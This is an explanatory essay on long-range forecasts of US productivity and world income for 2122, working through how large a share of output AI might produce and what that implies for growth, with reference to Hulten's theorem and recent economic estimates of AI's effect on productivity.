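# AI's share of economic output in 2122 and the growth of productivity

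## The forecasts for 2122 and the terms they use

People in rich countries have grown richer over the past two centuries mainly because each hour of work now produces more, which economists call rising productivity. Advanced artificial intelligence may change how fast productivity rises, and economists and forecasters disagree widely about how much. Advanced AI here means AI (with robots where a job needs them) that can do most of the work employers now pay people to do. In 2022 the forecasting website Metaculus ran a tournament with Our World in Data, a site that publishes long-run statistics on subjects such as income, health and energy, and asked its users to predict some of those statistics unusually far ahead, over the next hundred years.

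Metaculus published the results in February 2023, with a summary of the forecasters' reasoning about the United States in 2122. The forecasters expected advanced AI to produce "a significant portion of GDP" by about 2100, and they thought productivity might no longer depend on how many people there are or how long they work. Yet some of them expected US productivity to grow at "over double the current rate of 1.6%", or more than 3.2% a year. Productivity in American businesses grew by about 3.2% a year between 1995 and 2004, helped by the early internet. If machines did much of the work, and people could build more machines whenever they wanted more work done, productivity would probably grow faster than that. Whether the two expectations conflict depends largely on what they measure.

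### Output, productivity and shares of income

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the market value of all the finished goods and services that a country produces in a year. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation. If a bakery sells the same hundred loaves at twice the price, its contribution to GDP at current prices doubles, but its contribution to real GDP does not change. GDP per person is GDP divided by the population. To compare countries, economists usually convert currencies at purchasing power parity, which reflects what each currency buys at home.

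The American forecast for 2122 concerns labour productivity, which is real GDP divided by the hours people work. Machines' output counts towards GDP, but their running time does not count as hours worked. The US projections in the World Economic Forum's *Employment rates and economic growth* (2016) rest on the identity that output growth equals the growth of labour productivity plus the growth of hours. In the first quarter of 2026, according to the official figures in Predictsix's *Will productivity beat the 1.5% growth forecast in the 5/7 report?* (2026), the output of US businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 1.5% and hours at 0.7%, so productivity grew at 0.8%. Productivity can also rise without raising average income, since GDP per person stays the same if output per hour doubles and everyone works half as long.

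A second kind of productivity compares output with all inputs together, machines and buildings as well as labour. Economists call it total factor productivity, or TFP. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US agency that compiles these figures, uses the name multifactor productivity, and treats its growth as the part of output growth that added inputs cannot account for. New technology belongs there, along with economies of scale and better management. On the standard assumptions the two kinds fit together like this:

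growth of labour productivity = growth of TFP + (capital share × growth of capital per hour worked)

If owners of capital receive 40% of income, capital per hour worked grows by 2% a year and TFP grows by 0.8%, then labour productivity grows by 1.6% a year. Half of that growth comes from TFP, and the other half (40% of 2%) comes from equipping each worker with more machinery of the kind already in use. AI systems and the computers that run them are capital, so an economy can raise its labour productivity by installing more of them even if nobody improves them.

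The capital share in the formula is the fraction of GDP that goes to the owners of capital, and the labour share is the fraction that goes to people for their work. Predictsix gives the American labour share for early 2026 as 54.1% of business output, the lowest on record. The AI income share is the part of the capital share that goes to the owners of AI systems and their computers. It is easy to confuse with the task share, which is the fraction of production tasks that machines or AI perform. Calculators and spreadsheets do nearly all the arithmetic in an accountant's office but account for very little of its income, so their share of arithmetic tasks is close to one while their income share is close to zero.

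Growth compounds because each year's increase builds on the last, so small differences in the annual rate become very large differences in the result over a century.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Multiple after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 44 years | 4.9 |
| 2.5% | 28 years | 12 |
| 3.2% | 22 years | 23 |
| 12% | 6 years | about 83,000 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 250 billion |
| 40% | 2.1 years | about 400 trillion |

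Economists who write about AI usually use "explosive growth" to mean growth in world output of more than 30% a year. A rate of 3.2% is slow by that standard but fast compared with the American record, since it means keeping up the pace of the best recent decade for a century.

### The tournament

Metaculus chose 30 measures, from rice yields to stocks of nuclear warheads, and asked for forecasts of each in 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122, from one to a hundred years ahead. The public tournament was open to the site's 2,000 or more users, but the average question drew only 19 of them. Metaculus also engaged about 20 "Pro Forecasters" from the most accurate 2% of its users. Each Pro needed at least a year's experience, forecasts on at least 75 questions whose answers had since become known, and a history of explaining their reasoning. At least ten Pros answered each of 20 questions from the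 set of 30, including those on US productivity and world GDP per person.

Each forecaster spread probability over a range of values. Metaculus then charted the median, which has half the probability on either side, and the quartiles, which enclose the middle half. It used the median of the Pros' predictions and, for the public, what it calls the Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to people with good records. One reader who commented on the published results had expected many of the extrapolations to be much more extreme, towards either doom or utopia, and suspected that many of the extreme outcomes lay outside the quartiles. The suspicion is reasonable, because a forecaster could give explosive growth a 20% chance without the upper quartile showing it.

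Metaculus' tournament page, *Forecasting Our World in Data*, lists a prize pool of $20,000. Of this, $8,000 rewarded accuracy for 2023 and another $8,000 rewarded accuracy for 2025. For the three longer horizons, Metaculus offered no accuracy prizes, only $4,000 for good comments. It is hard to see what else it could have done, since forecasts for 2122 can't be scored before 2123. As a result, the long-range forecasters were rewarded only for explaining themselves well. They had shown skill at forecasting a few years ahead, but nobody has yet shown skill at these longer horizons.

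### Extinction, collapse and the definition of a human

For most of the questions, if humanity went extinct or ceased to have a developed society before the year in question, Metaculus would declare the answer ambiguous and the forecasts would not count. The thresholds were a population below 5% of its previous peak and world GDP below $100 billion, less than a thousandth of the present figure. Forecasters working on US productivity therefore had to estimate how productive an hour of work would be if people and industry survived.

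The forecasts of world population, which had no such clause, offer a rough estimate of how much of the future this one excludes. Forecasters suggested a 16% chance of fewer than 500 million people in 2122, which is close to the 5% line if the population peaks at around ten billion. If all of those futures would otherwise have counted as very low productivity, the median with the clause would sit at the 58th percentile of the distribution without it, a noticeable but not dramatic increase.

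The clause also excludes some prosperous futures, and this bears directly on AI. Metaculus defined humans as beings who could have children with a typical person of 2022, given medical help that could have existed in 1900. A civilisation made up mostly of uploads (human minds running on computers) or heavily modified people would count as extinct under this rule, however rich it was. Metaculus conceded that such a future might be a good one but excluded it for clarity. The clause therefore removes some of the fastest-growing worlds a forecaster could imagine along with the ruined ones, and nobody can tell from the published figures which exclusion moves the median more.

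The forecast for world GDP per person followed different rules. In *What will world real GDP growth per capita be in the following years?*, Metaculus user RyanBeck (2022) kept collapse in the forecast and counted extinction as a result below the bottom of the answer scale, which was a fall of 10% a year. Only extinction could plausibly fall below the scale, because a 10% annual fall from 2020 to 2122 would leave the average person with an income of about 35 cents a year. By March 2025, the combined public forecast put roughly 1% probability on results below the scale. The low end of the GDP forecast therefore consists almost entirely of poor or stagnant worlds where people survive.

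### The growth rates for 2122

The written summary gives a growth rate for US productivity but no level. It reports that "some" of the forecasters expected "over double" 1.6%, which means more than 3.2%, with no upper limit given. Others in the group may have expected well below 3.2%, or far above it. "Slow growth" describes at most part of the group. Output per hour in the United States was about $77 when the tournament began. After a century, it would reach roughly $375 at 1.6% annual growth and about $1,800 at 3.2%.

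For 2023 the forecasters wrote that productivity growth would average about 2.5% "for the foreseeable future". They took this rate to be above the 1.07% of 2015–2019 but below the 2.31% of the dot-com boom, though it is above both. Public forecasts for the same measure, in RyanBeck's (2022) *What will productivity be in the United States in the following years?*, have since risen. Around September 2025 the medians, which also appear beside RyanBeck's question on world GDP, were $78.50 for 2025 and $99 for 2032, implying growth of about 3.4% a year. A forecaster who expected 3.2% or a little more for the whole century was therefore predicting no acceleration beyond what the site's users later expected for the late 2020s and early 2030s.

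Metaculus published forecast distributions for the average annual growth of world GDP per person since 2020, so the figure for 2122 covers 102 years. At publication, the Metaculus Prediction was 3.9% a year, with quartiles of 2.0% and 5.8%. The plain community median was 5.6%, with quartiles of 1.9% and 11.5%. Over 102 years, growth of 3.9% a year would multiply income by about 50 and growth of 5.6% by about 260, so the choice between two ways of combining the same answers changes the result about fivefold.

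Only eight people had answered by then. In October 2022, the community median had risen from 4.0% to 10.2% when a fourth person answered. By March 2025 there were 33 forecasters, and the median was 3.7%, with quartiles of 1.5% and 7.2%. This later median deserves more trust than the earlier ones, if only because one new forecast can no longer double it.

One figure in the published summary is wrong. Metaculus wrote that some forecasters had calculated growth as high as 40% a year through 2122, and that this would make output per person 78,000 times what it is now. Growth of 40% a year would pass that multiple after about 33 years and reach about 4 × 10^14 after a century. Reaching 78,000 in a hundred years takes growth of about 12% a year. That rate was near the upper quartile of the community forecast at the time, and 40% was the top of the answer scale, so someone may have combined two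 different numbers. Either way, neither figure is good evidence of what a typical forecaster believed. The same summary is correct that reaching $60,000 per person in 2052, from about $16,200 in 2020, requires growth of 4.2% a year.

A modest average over a century can also conceal a short explosion in growth followed by a long period of slow growth, though not an explosion that lasts. In a separate Metaculus question, *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow…*, 166 users put the chance at 59% that world output would grow by 30% or more in at least one of the fifteen years after human-level AI arrives. This can be compatible with medians of 4% or 5%. The question requires only one such year, but even fifteen years at 30% would multiply output by 51. A century averaging 5.6% could include those fifteen years and still have growth of about 1.9% a year in the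 remaining 87 (setting changes in population aside). At an average of 3.9%, the fifteen years would account for the whole century's growth. A hundred years of productivity growth at 3.2% would produce the same total gain as twelve years at 30%.

### The reasoning for 2052 and 2122

In their comments for 2052, forecasters expected a much smaller American workforce, with simple tasks heavily automated and some AI assistance in nearly all the others. Those still employed would be far more productive than workers in 2022. Work by biological humans would become increasingly redundant, because artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at every kind of task) or sped-up uploads could do it better and faster. Many expected productivity to rise by more than GDP per person, because they thought hours of work would fall faster than the population could grow. Forecasters also allowed for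 war, political breakdown or a disaster that cripples the economy.

The forecasters were more restrained about world GDP in 2052, describing a possible "light take-off" from automation, cheaper energy and better health and education. They also suggested that deflation might offset the gains "in GDP terms" if automation makes many goods cheaper. This argument is doubtful, because real GDP is adjusted for changes in the price level and so does not fall just because prices do. Falling prices can, however, shrink the weight of the cheapened goods in the total, so that later improvements in making them add less to measured growth. The forecasters may have had this in mind, since for 2025 they noted that it is hard to predict how a technology like AI will affect "chain-weighted" GDP, whose weights statisticians keep updating.

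In their comments, forecasters expect that by 2122 people will long since have invented most basic technologies. They expect energy to be cheap, most goods and services to cost close to nothing, and most countries to have economies as advanced as Scandinavia's today. The prediction about Scandinavia is surprisingly modest. Scandinavian incomes are about $60,000 per person, and the world would reach that level by 2122 with growth of only 1.3% a year. The Metaculus Prediction of early 2023 and the community median of 2025 imply roughly $600,000 to $800,000 per person. Either the comments describe a minimum, or the people who wrote them expected less growth than the people who entered the numbers.

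Answers to other questions in the tournament suggest the opposite. Forecasters answering the question about the cost of reading a human genome were confident that artificial general intelligence would have existed for decades by 2122 and would have drastically changed the human condition. One Pro's base case for the fastest supercomputer was roughly 10^42 operations a second, up from about 10^18 in 2022, a rise of about 24 orders of magnitude, or 74% a year for a century. Anyone who expects both that increase and a 23-fold rise in output per hour must think that additional computing power becomes almost worthless, or that something other than computing limits production.

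No question in the tournament covered AI's share of output. The nearest was about annual investment in AI companies, and the forecasters doubted that the term "AI company" would still mean anything by 2052. The expectation that AI will produce a significant portion of GDP comes from Metaculus's summary of comments on the productivity question. It has no median, no quartiles, and no rule for deciding whether it came true. Metaculus also did not explain how to attribute output to AI when people, buildings and energy also contribute to it. If AI performed 80% of tasks, the expectation as worded would be met whether AI's owners earned 5% of the income or 80%.

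## How much output AI must add to reach a large share

The share of GDP that AI produces could mean any of four quantities: the task share, the AI income share, the value added of the AI industry (what AI companies sell minus what they buy from other firms), or the counterfactual share (the fraction of output that would not exist without AI).

### One economy with four different shares

Imagine a small country where medical care is the only thing sold to consumers, and clinics sell $100 million of it a year. The care involves 100 kinds of task, and AI does 80 of them, such as reading scans and writing up notes. The clinics pay $12 million a year to an AI company, which spends $2 million on electricity and $3 million on its staff and keeps $7 million for its owners. The clinics also run some AI on their own computers, which earns them another $8 million. Without AI, the same doctors and nurses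 could supply only $40 million of care.

| Meaning of AI's share | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Task share | 80 of 100 kinds of task | 80% |
| Counterfactual share | $60 million of care lost, out of $100 million | 60% |
| AI income share | $7 million + $8 million | 15% |
| Value added of the AI industry | $12 million − $2 million | 10% |

The four figures can also change independently. If the AI company had no competitors and charged $36 million for the same service, its value added would rise from 10% to 34% of GDP, even though AI would do no more tasks and the clinics would depend on it no more than before.

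An industry's share of GDP is usually measured by its value added, because the value added of all industries sums to GDP. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), who work at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, explain in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* how the bureau could calculate AI's value added. Statisticians would list the relevant products, estimate how much of each broader product category is AI, and work out which industries earn the money. The bureau already does this for the digital economy, which made up 10.0% of American GDP in 2022. It has no figure for AI, partly because its tables contain no product category that covers only AI. Statisticians would also have to decide whether building a data centre counts as producing AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) instead uses entire industries, such as computer manufacturing and computer systems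 design, so it probably overstates AI's contribution.

The AI income share is no easier to observe, because national accounts do not list AI as a separate input. Firms also increasingly rent AI over the internet, and accountants often record the rent as payment for a service. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) treats AI as capital made up of software, data and computing power. If the clinics scrapped their own computers and paid the AI company $8 million more to do the same work, the AI industry's value added would rise from 10% to 18% of GDP, but the AI income share would stay at 15%.

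*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) proposes a measure called AI GDP. Korinek and McKelvey imagine all data centres and AI laboratories on an island that buys electricity and human labour from the mainland and sells AI services back. AI GDP is the value of those services, plus the value of training new models, minus the cost of the electricity and labour. Because it leaves out wages, it is closer to the AI income share than to the industry's value added. They estimate that AI GDP in the United States was $251 billion in 2025, less than 1% of GDP.

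The counterfactual share depends on what people would do without the AI, so no accounting rule can settle it. If the AI failed overnight, the clinics might not manage even $40 million of care, but given ten years to hire and retrain, they might manage more. Counterfactual shares also don't have to sum to 100%. The clinics would lose 60% of their output without AI and perhaps all of it without doctors, so it makes little sense to ask how much of the care each "really" produces.

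### AI's output added to people's output

The relation between AI's share and growth is easiest to see when the two kinds of work are separate. Suppose that a bakery run by robots opens beside one run by people, both sell the same bread, and the price never changes. Total output is then the people's output plus the robots'. If AI's share of the total is *s*, people produce the remaining 1 − *s*, and therefore:

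total output = human output ÷ (1 − *s*)

If AI produces 80% of economic output, people produce the other 20%, so total output is five times what people produce. If AI's share rises from zero to 80% over a hundred years, while people work as many hours as they do now and produce as much per hour, total output must grow fivefold. The annual growth rate *g* then satisfies (1 + *g*)^100 = 5, which gives about 1.6%.

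People may also become more productive without AI. In the last column of the table below, human output per hour grows by 1.6% a year, the current American rate that the forecasters used.

| AI's share after 100 years | Total output relative to human output | Growth per year if human output per hour is flat | Growth per year if human output per hour grows 1.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 0.7% | 2.3% |
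| 80% | 5 times | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| 90% | 10 times | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| 99% | 100 times | 4.7% | 6.4% |

An 80% share in 2122 thus corresponds to growth of about 3.2% a year, roughly what some of the Metaculus forecasters expected. This is double the current rate by coincidence, because a century of growth at 1.6% multiplies output by 4.9 and an 80% share requires another factor of five.

On these assumptions, AI could reach a large share of output within a century while growth stays slow. Even a 99% share requires growth of only 6.4% a year, far below the 30% that economists call explosive. Someone who expects explosive growth needs a further reason, such as a fast transition or AI output that keeps multiplying after it exceeds human output.

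It isn't obvious which of the two growth columns is more realistic. Human output per hour has grown for a long time because people kept inventing things, and AI may be the next such invention. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet, without speeding up. Perhaps each of these technologies kept growth from slowing down, and AI will do the same for a while. In that case, output without AI would hardly grow. Growth of 2% a year multiplies income by 7.2 in a century, so if all of it came from AI, AI's counterfactual share would be 86% without any acceleration in the statistics. Jones calls this view pessimistic but possible, and expects AI to change the world much more than the internet did.

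### Prices, joint work and hours

Unlike the bread in the example, AI services do not have a fixed price. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of AI answers of a given quality has been falling by about 94% a year. At each year's own prices, American AI GDP grew sixfold between 2023 and 2025, from $42 billion to $251 billion. At 2023 prices, it grew more than 700-fold to $31 trillion, about as much as the entire US economy produced in 2025. AI's share in 2025 was therefore either below 1% or around half, depending on which year's prices one uses, and it is hard to believe that American output would have halved without AI that year. Korinek and McKelvey measure quality by benchmark scores, and they accept that economic value may not rise in proportion to those scores.

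If AI's prices keep falling this way, its share of spending can stay small however much work it does. Korinek and McKelvey think the fall may slow or reverse once AI can replace workers widely, because buyers will then compare its price with a human wage rather than with last year's AI. The bakery calculation would then be more accurate.

Adding the two outputs together is also a simplification, because most AI services today are inputs to something else. The AI company in the clinic economy, for example, sells nothing to patients. For the counterfactual share, the formula is still true by definition. If 60% of output would vanish without AI, total output is 2.5 times what would remain. The formula fails for the other measures. The clinics' AI income share of 15% would suggest that AI multiplies output by only 1.18, while the task share of 80% would suggest a factor of five.

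AI's share of income gives a rough minimum for the share of output that would be lost without AI. Buyers in a competitive market pay the same price for every unit of AI work, and that price reflects what the least useful unit is worth to them. The other units are worth more than they cost, so losing all AI work would usually reduce output by more than AI's income. An AI income share of 80% would then mean that AI had multiplied output at least fivefold, given the same people and other equipment. But the true loss could be smaller, because without AI investors would have put their money into other machines.

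Hours of work may also change. According to Wright (2006), in *Science, Technology, and Productivity*, the average American work week fell from more than sixty hours in the mid-nineteenth century to forty in the 1930s. Falling hours reduce human output, but they do not change the relation between AI's share and output per hour. If hours halved over the century and AI still ended with 80%, total output would grow by only 2.5% a year, but output per hour would still grow by 3.2%. If AI instead produced as much as it would have with constant hours, its share would end at 89% because people would produce less, and output per hour would grow by 3.9% a year.

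### How the speed of the transition changes growth

Reaching the same share sooner requires much faster growth. In the next table, human output per hour again grows by 1.6% a year, and hours are constant.

| AI's share at the end | Growth per year over 100 years | Over 50 years | Over 20 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 5.2% | 8.9% |
| 80% | 3.2% | 4.9% | 10% | 19% |
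| 90% | 4.0% | 6.4% | 14% | 28% |
| 99% | 6.4% | 11% | 28% | 61% |

Growth of 19% a year for a decade would be far outside American experience. For growth to average more than 30% a year, AI would have to reach its 80% share within about six and a half years. Once the share stops rising, AI's output grows at the same rate as people's output, and total growth falls back to 1.6%. A forecast for 2122 alone is therefore compatible with a fast or a slow transition.

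Metaculus users implicitly forecast a fast transition when they gave a 59% chance to at least one year of 30% growth soon after human-level AI. In the bakery model, output grows 30% in a year only if AI's share rises from, say, 10% to 30%, or from 50% to 61%, during that year.

Growth can be uneven even if the transition takes the whole century. For growth to hold steady at 3.2%, AI would have to add much of its output early, reaching a 15% share after ten years and 55% after fifty. If AI instead starts at 1% of output and its own output grows at a constant rate, that rate must be 7.9% a year for AI to reach 80% after a century. Its share is still only 17% halfway through. Growth of the whole economy starts at about 1.7% a year, reaches 2.6% at the halfway point, and is 6.6% by the end, still rising towards 7.9%. Average growth is 3.2% in both cases, but describing it as "slow growth" would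 be fair only in the steady case. In the other, it would be misleading, because the economy would be doubling every eleven years by 2122.

According to Jones, electricity and computers each took about fifty years to change the economy. Wright notes that the basic technology for electrifying factories had existed for more than a generation before it raised productivity sharply in the 1920s. One explanation is that firms have to reorganise their work before a new technology makes them more productive. Jones expects AI to change the economy slowly too, because output will depend on the tasks that machines still do badly. He concludes from simulations based on this idea that growth could explode, but slowly.

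This evidence favours the fifty-year column over the ten-year one, though not decisively. Factory owners in 1900 needed engineers and managers to redesign their plants, and skilled people were scarce. Korinek and McKelvey argue that the supply of human labour need not limit AI as it limited earlier technologies. If AI can do much of the redesigning, past delays are a weaker guide to how long AI's adoption will take.

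### The share of today's output that depends on inventions since 1900

Technology has already come to account for a large share of output over about a century. The US Federal Reserve published average growth rates of output per hour in American business (excluding farms) for seven periods between 1890 and 2016. The slowest was 2004–2016, at 1.39% a year, and the fastest was 1948–1973, at 3.19%. Compounded from 1900, these rates multiply output per hour by about 12 by 2016, an average of 2.2% a year. At the productivity of 1900, Americans in 2016 would have produced about 8% of what they did, so the other 92% depended on productivity growth since 1900.

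Other data give similar results. Growth rates from the economic historian Angus Maddison, which Wright reproduces, imply that productivity in the whole US economy rose ninefold between 1900 and 1998. The Federal Reserve's figures imply a slightly smaller rise over the same years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts average productivity growth between 1947 and 2018 at 2.1% a year, so more than three quarters of 2018's output would be missing if productivity had stayed at its 1947 level. In *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work*, Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues (2025) estimate that an hour of work worldwide produced about €0.7 in 1800 and €16 in 2025, after adjusting for prices. About 96% of today's output per hour would be missing if productivity had stayed at its 1800 level, even though growth averaged only 1.4% a year over those 225 years.

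Some of the American growth came from better-educated workers rather than new machines and methods. The Federal Reserve also divided growth from 1948 to 2016 into contributions from innovation, investment and labour quality. Labour quality accounted for about a tenth of the growth. If that was also true before 1948, excluding it lowers the loss of output per hour from 92% to 89%. Investment accounted for roughly another third, though some of it was spent on more machines of kinds that already existed in 1900. Even if all the investment and education remained, removing innovation alone would reduce output per hour by around three quarters. Jones and Tonetti similarly find that freezing the set of automated tasks in 1950 would have eliminated 87% of later TFP growth in American private business.

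All of these percentages are less exact than they look. Economists have to value the output of different years at common prices, and Wright shows that the choice of base year changes the measured trend. An economy limited to the methods of 1900 also could not make antibiotics or mobile phones at any price, and no percentage fully measures that loss. "Everything invented since 1900" is also a much broader category than AI, which would have to account for most of the next century's improvements to match it.

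By the counterfactual measure, modern technology already produces most of American output, and it replaced the technology of 1900 while growth stayed near 2% a year. Hardly anyone describes the economy that way, because people still work alongside machines and receive more than half of business income.

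## When AI takes over much work but saves little cost

AI could take over much of the work people still do, and the income from it, without making the economy much more productive. If a firm replaces a clerk who costs $50,000 a year with software that costs $49,000, the software's owner receives nearly all of the clerk's former pay, but the firm saves only $1,000. Economists estimate the economy-wide gain by adding up such savings.

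### Hulten's theorem

The rule for adding them up comes from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. For a small improvement in one part of the economy:

gain in TFP ≈ share of the affected tasks in total costs × fraction of their cost saved

If bookkeeping makes up 2% of an economy's costs and a new tool makes it 10% cheaper, TFP rises by about 0.2%. The tool frees a tenth of the resources that went into bookkeeping, and firms can use them to produce something else of equal value. The calculation doesn't depend on who buys bookkeeping or how badly they need it.

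*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2017) examines where the theorem, which is an approximation for small changes, stops being accurate. Walmart's sales and those of American electricity producers are each worth about 4% of GDP, so by the theorem an equal setback to either should reduce output by the same amount. But shoppers can go to another store, while most factories can't run without power, so a large loss of electricity would do far more damage. For the oil shocks of the 1970s, the theorem implies a loss of 0.23% of world output, while Baqaee and Farhi's more exact formula gives 0.61%. By contrast, the theorem overstates the gain from making one kind of work much cheaper when that work is useful only in combination with other kinds.

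The theorem also assumes an efficient economy, in which every price and wage reflects what the same resources could produce elsewhere. Monopolies violate this assumption, as do jobs that pay more than the worker could earn anywhere else.

### AI in half of all work

Suppose an economy sells only parcel deliveries, and each delivery takes $50 of office work and $50 of driving. Neither kind of work can replace the other. AI then takes over all the office work, while people keep driving.

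| AI's cost per delivery | Saving on office work | Total cost per delivery | Gain in TFP | AI's share of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $45 | 10% | $95 | 5% | 47% |
| $25 | 50% | $75 | 33% | 33% |
| $5 | 90% | $55 | 82% | 9% |

When office work is half of total costs and AI makes it 10% cheaper, Hulten's theorem accurately gives a gain of 5%. With a 90% saving, the formula gives 45%, which is how much the cost of a delivery falls. The same resources then produce 82% more deliveries. Applying the theorem in many small steps, with office work always at half of total costs, would instead multiply output by 3.2. The true gain is smaller because office work's share of costs shrinks as it gets cheaper.

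In this economy, a large income share and a large gain pull against each other. AI earns nearly half of all income only while it costs nearly as much as the people it replaced. If AI took over tasks worth 80% of costs and saved 10% on them, it would end up with 78% of costs, and TFP would rise by 9%. Over a century that is less than 0.1% a year. (The share falls less, or even rises, if cheap AI work can stand in for other work.)

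Output per hour can rise by more than TFP, because AI is capital and investors can add to it. Each delivery now takes half as much human work. If the clerks all become drivers, and investors build enough AI to handle twice as many deliveries, output per hour doubles whether AI costs $45 or $5. But workers gain much less if AI costs $45, because almost all the extra output goes to pay for it. An hour's pay then buys only 5% more than before, compared with 82% more if AI costs $5.

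As with the two bakeries, a doubling over a century requires growth of only 0.7% a year, and the fivefold rise that would follow if AI took over 80% of the work requires 1.6%. Small cost savings are therefore compatible with a very large AI share and slow growth in labour productivity. The exception is when AI's cost consists mostly of wages for the people who build and run it. Output per hour then rises by only 5%, but AI's owners don't earn much either.

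### Estimates for the AI of the 2020s

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used a version of Hulten's theorem to estimate what AI will add to American TFP within ten years. He and the economists who followed him split the formula into four inputs:

gain in TFP = share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI × fraction of those worth automating × saving in labour cost × labour's share of the cost of those tasks

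A task is "exposed" if AI could do most of it or greatly speed it up. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists the inputs from a 2024 draft of Acemoglu's paper. About 20% of tasks are exposed, and firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those, so AI affects 4.6% of all tasks. AI saves 27% of the labour on these tasks, and labour is 57% of their cost, so TFP rises by 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07% a year. Acemoglu suspects that even this is too high, because the early studies measured tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Allowing for harder tasks reduces the gain to 0.53%.

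Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different evidence into the same formula and got a result almost ten times as large. They set exposure at 60%, using a study based on workers' abilities instead of their tasks. They raised the fraction worth automating to 50%, because computing costs have been falling by 22% a year. They raised the labour saving to 40% by including a study of programmers that Acemoglu had left out as too narrow. The product is 6.8% over ten years. Other published values for the inputs give anything from 0.07% to 1.24% a year. Their comparisons with electricity in 1920s Europe and computers in the United States around 2000 suggest that AI could add 1.3 or 0.8 percentage points a year, respectively, until firms have finished adopting it.

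*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) made a longer projection for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Arnon puts exposure at 40%, twice Acemoglu's figure, although both start from the same ratings of tasks. The raters scored a task 0.5 if AI could do between 50% and 90% of it. Acemoglu took that score to mean half of the work and left those tasks out, while Arnon counted them at 70%. Arnon also added an adoption timetable based on how personal computers, the internet and cloud computing spread through workplaces.

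| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Arnon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Fraction worth automating | 23% | 50% | 23%, rising later |
| Tasks affected | 4.6% | 30% | just under 10%, rising to 15% |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 25%, rising to 40% |
| Total gain | 0.7% in ten years | 6.8% in ten years | 1.5% by 2035, 3.7% by 2075 |

In Arnon's projection, AI's contribution to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then falls to less than 0.04, as firms run out of profitable new uses. GDP in 2075 is 3.7% higher than it would have been without AI, an average of 0.07% a year.

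Some of these inputs are out of date in 2026. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, the use of AI to interpret images, at the costs of the time. The study projected that the figure would reach about 80% within ten years if those costs halved every year, and Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of AI answers has been falling much faster than that. Firms also have to pay for installing AI and reorganising work around it, so adoption won't rise as fast as prices fall, but 23% is now too low as a long-run figure. The exposure ratings are out of date too, because they describe what language models could do in 2023, and today's models can carry out long pieces of office work on their own. The ratings also leave out robots. In Arnon's figures, 75.5% of office support work is exposed, but only 8.9% of construction and 2.6% of cleaning and groundskeeping.

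The labour saving of 27% fits later evidence better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites gains of 15–30% in most workplace experiments and 20–60% in controlled studies. But these experiments mainly measure how much faster people work with an AI assistant. When AI does a whole task alone, the firm saves the wage minus the cost of the AI, which could be far more than 27%.

The size of the cost savings matters most over a century, because exposure and adoption can't exceed 100%. If AI took over 80% of all tasks and the other two inputs stayed at Acemoglu's values, costs would fall by 12% and TFP would rise by 14%, or 0.13% a year for a hundred years. So if the savings are modest, this method gives slow growth however many tasks AI takes over. Estimates from the method still vary widely, as *AI Economics* (2026) describes. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, applied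 the same framework to data on how people use Claude and estimated a gain of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year. That is 12 to 30 times the 0.06 points that *AI Economics* quotes for Acemoglu.

None of the three estimates in the table includes AI's effect on research. Aghion and Bunel therefore regard theirs as a lower bound, because AI that helps people invent things could raise growth permanently.

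### "So-so" automation

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) call machines that displace workers but barely raise productivity "so-so technologies". One of their examples is automated customer service, which replaced human agents even though most people consider it poor. Productivity gains are smallest when the displaced workers were productive relative to their pay and the machine is only slightly cheaper. The same machine also adds less where labour is plentiful and cheap. If AI displaced so many people that wages fell, further automation would save less.

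American history since 1947 loosely fits this description. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation reduced the demand for labour by 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987, and that new kinds of work offset almost all of the loss. Between 1987 and 2017, automation reduced demand by 0.70% a year, and new work offset only half of it. As automation sped up, growth in GDP per person slowed from 2.4% to 1.54% a year, though other things could have caused the slowdown. Acemoglu and Restrepo infer automation from falls in each industry's labour share that wages and capital costs can't explain, assuming that markets are competitive. If firms had instead gained the power to charge more, the labour share would have fallen in much the same way.

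Automation may also save a firm money without benefiting the economy. Suppose that a union contract gives a worker $27 an hour, and that the best other job available pays $20. A machine that does the work for $25 an hour saves the firm $2. But the economy spends $25 of resources to free a worker who then produces only $20 elsewhere, so it loses $5. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) finds that American firms automated many such jobs between 1980 and 2016, with wages about 35% above what the workers could have earned elsewhere. Savings from automation would have raised TFP by 3%, but this kind of waste cancelled 60–90% of the gain, leaving a net increase of 0.3% to 1.3% over 36 years.

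Taxes can push firms in the same direction. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument that governments encourage too much automation by taxing wages while letting firms deduct the cost of machines. Competition can also lead to too much automation. In the model of *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), each firm automates more than is efficient because it hopes to win customers from the others, but when all of them do so, none gains any. Better AI increases this excess automation but also makes goods cheaper, so the model does not imply that better AI makes people worse off overall.

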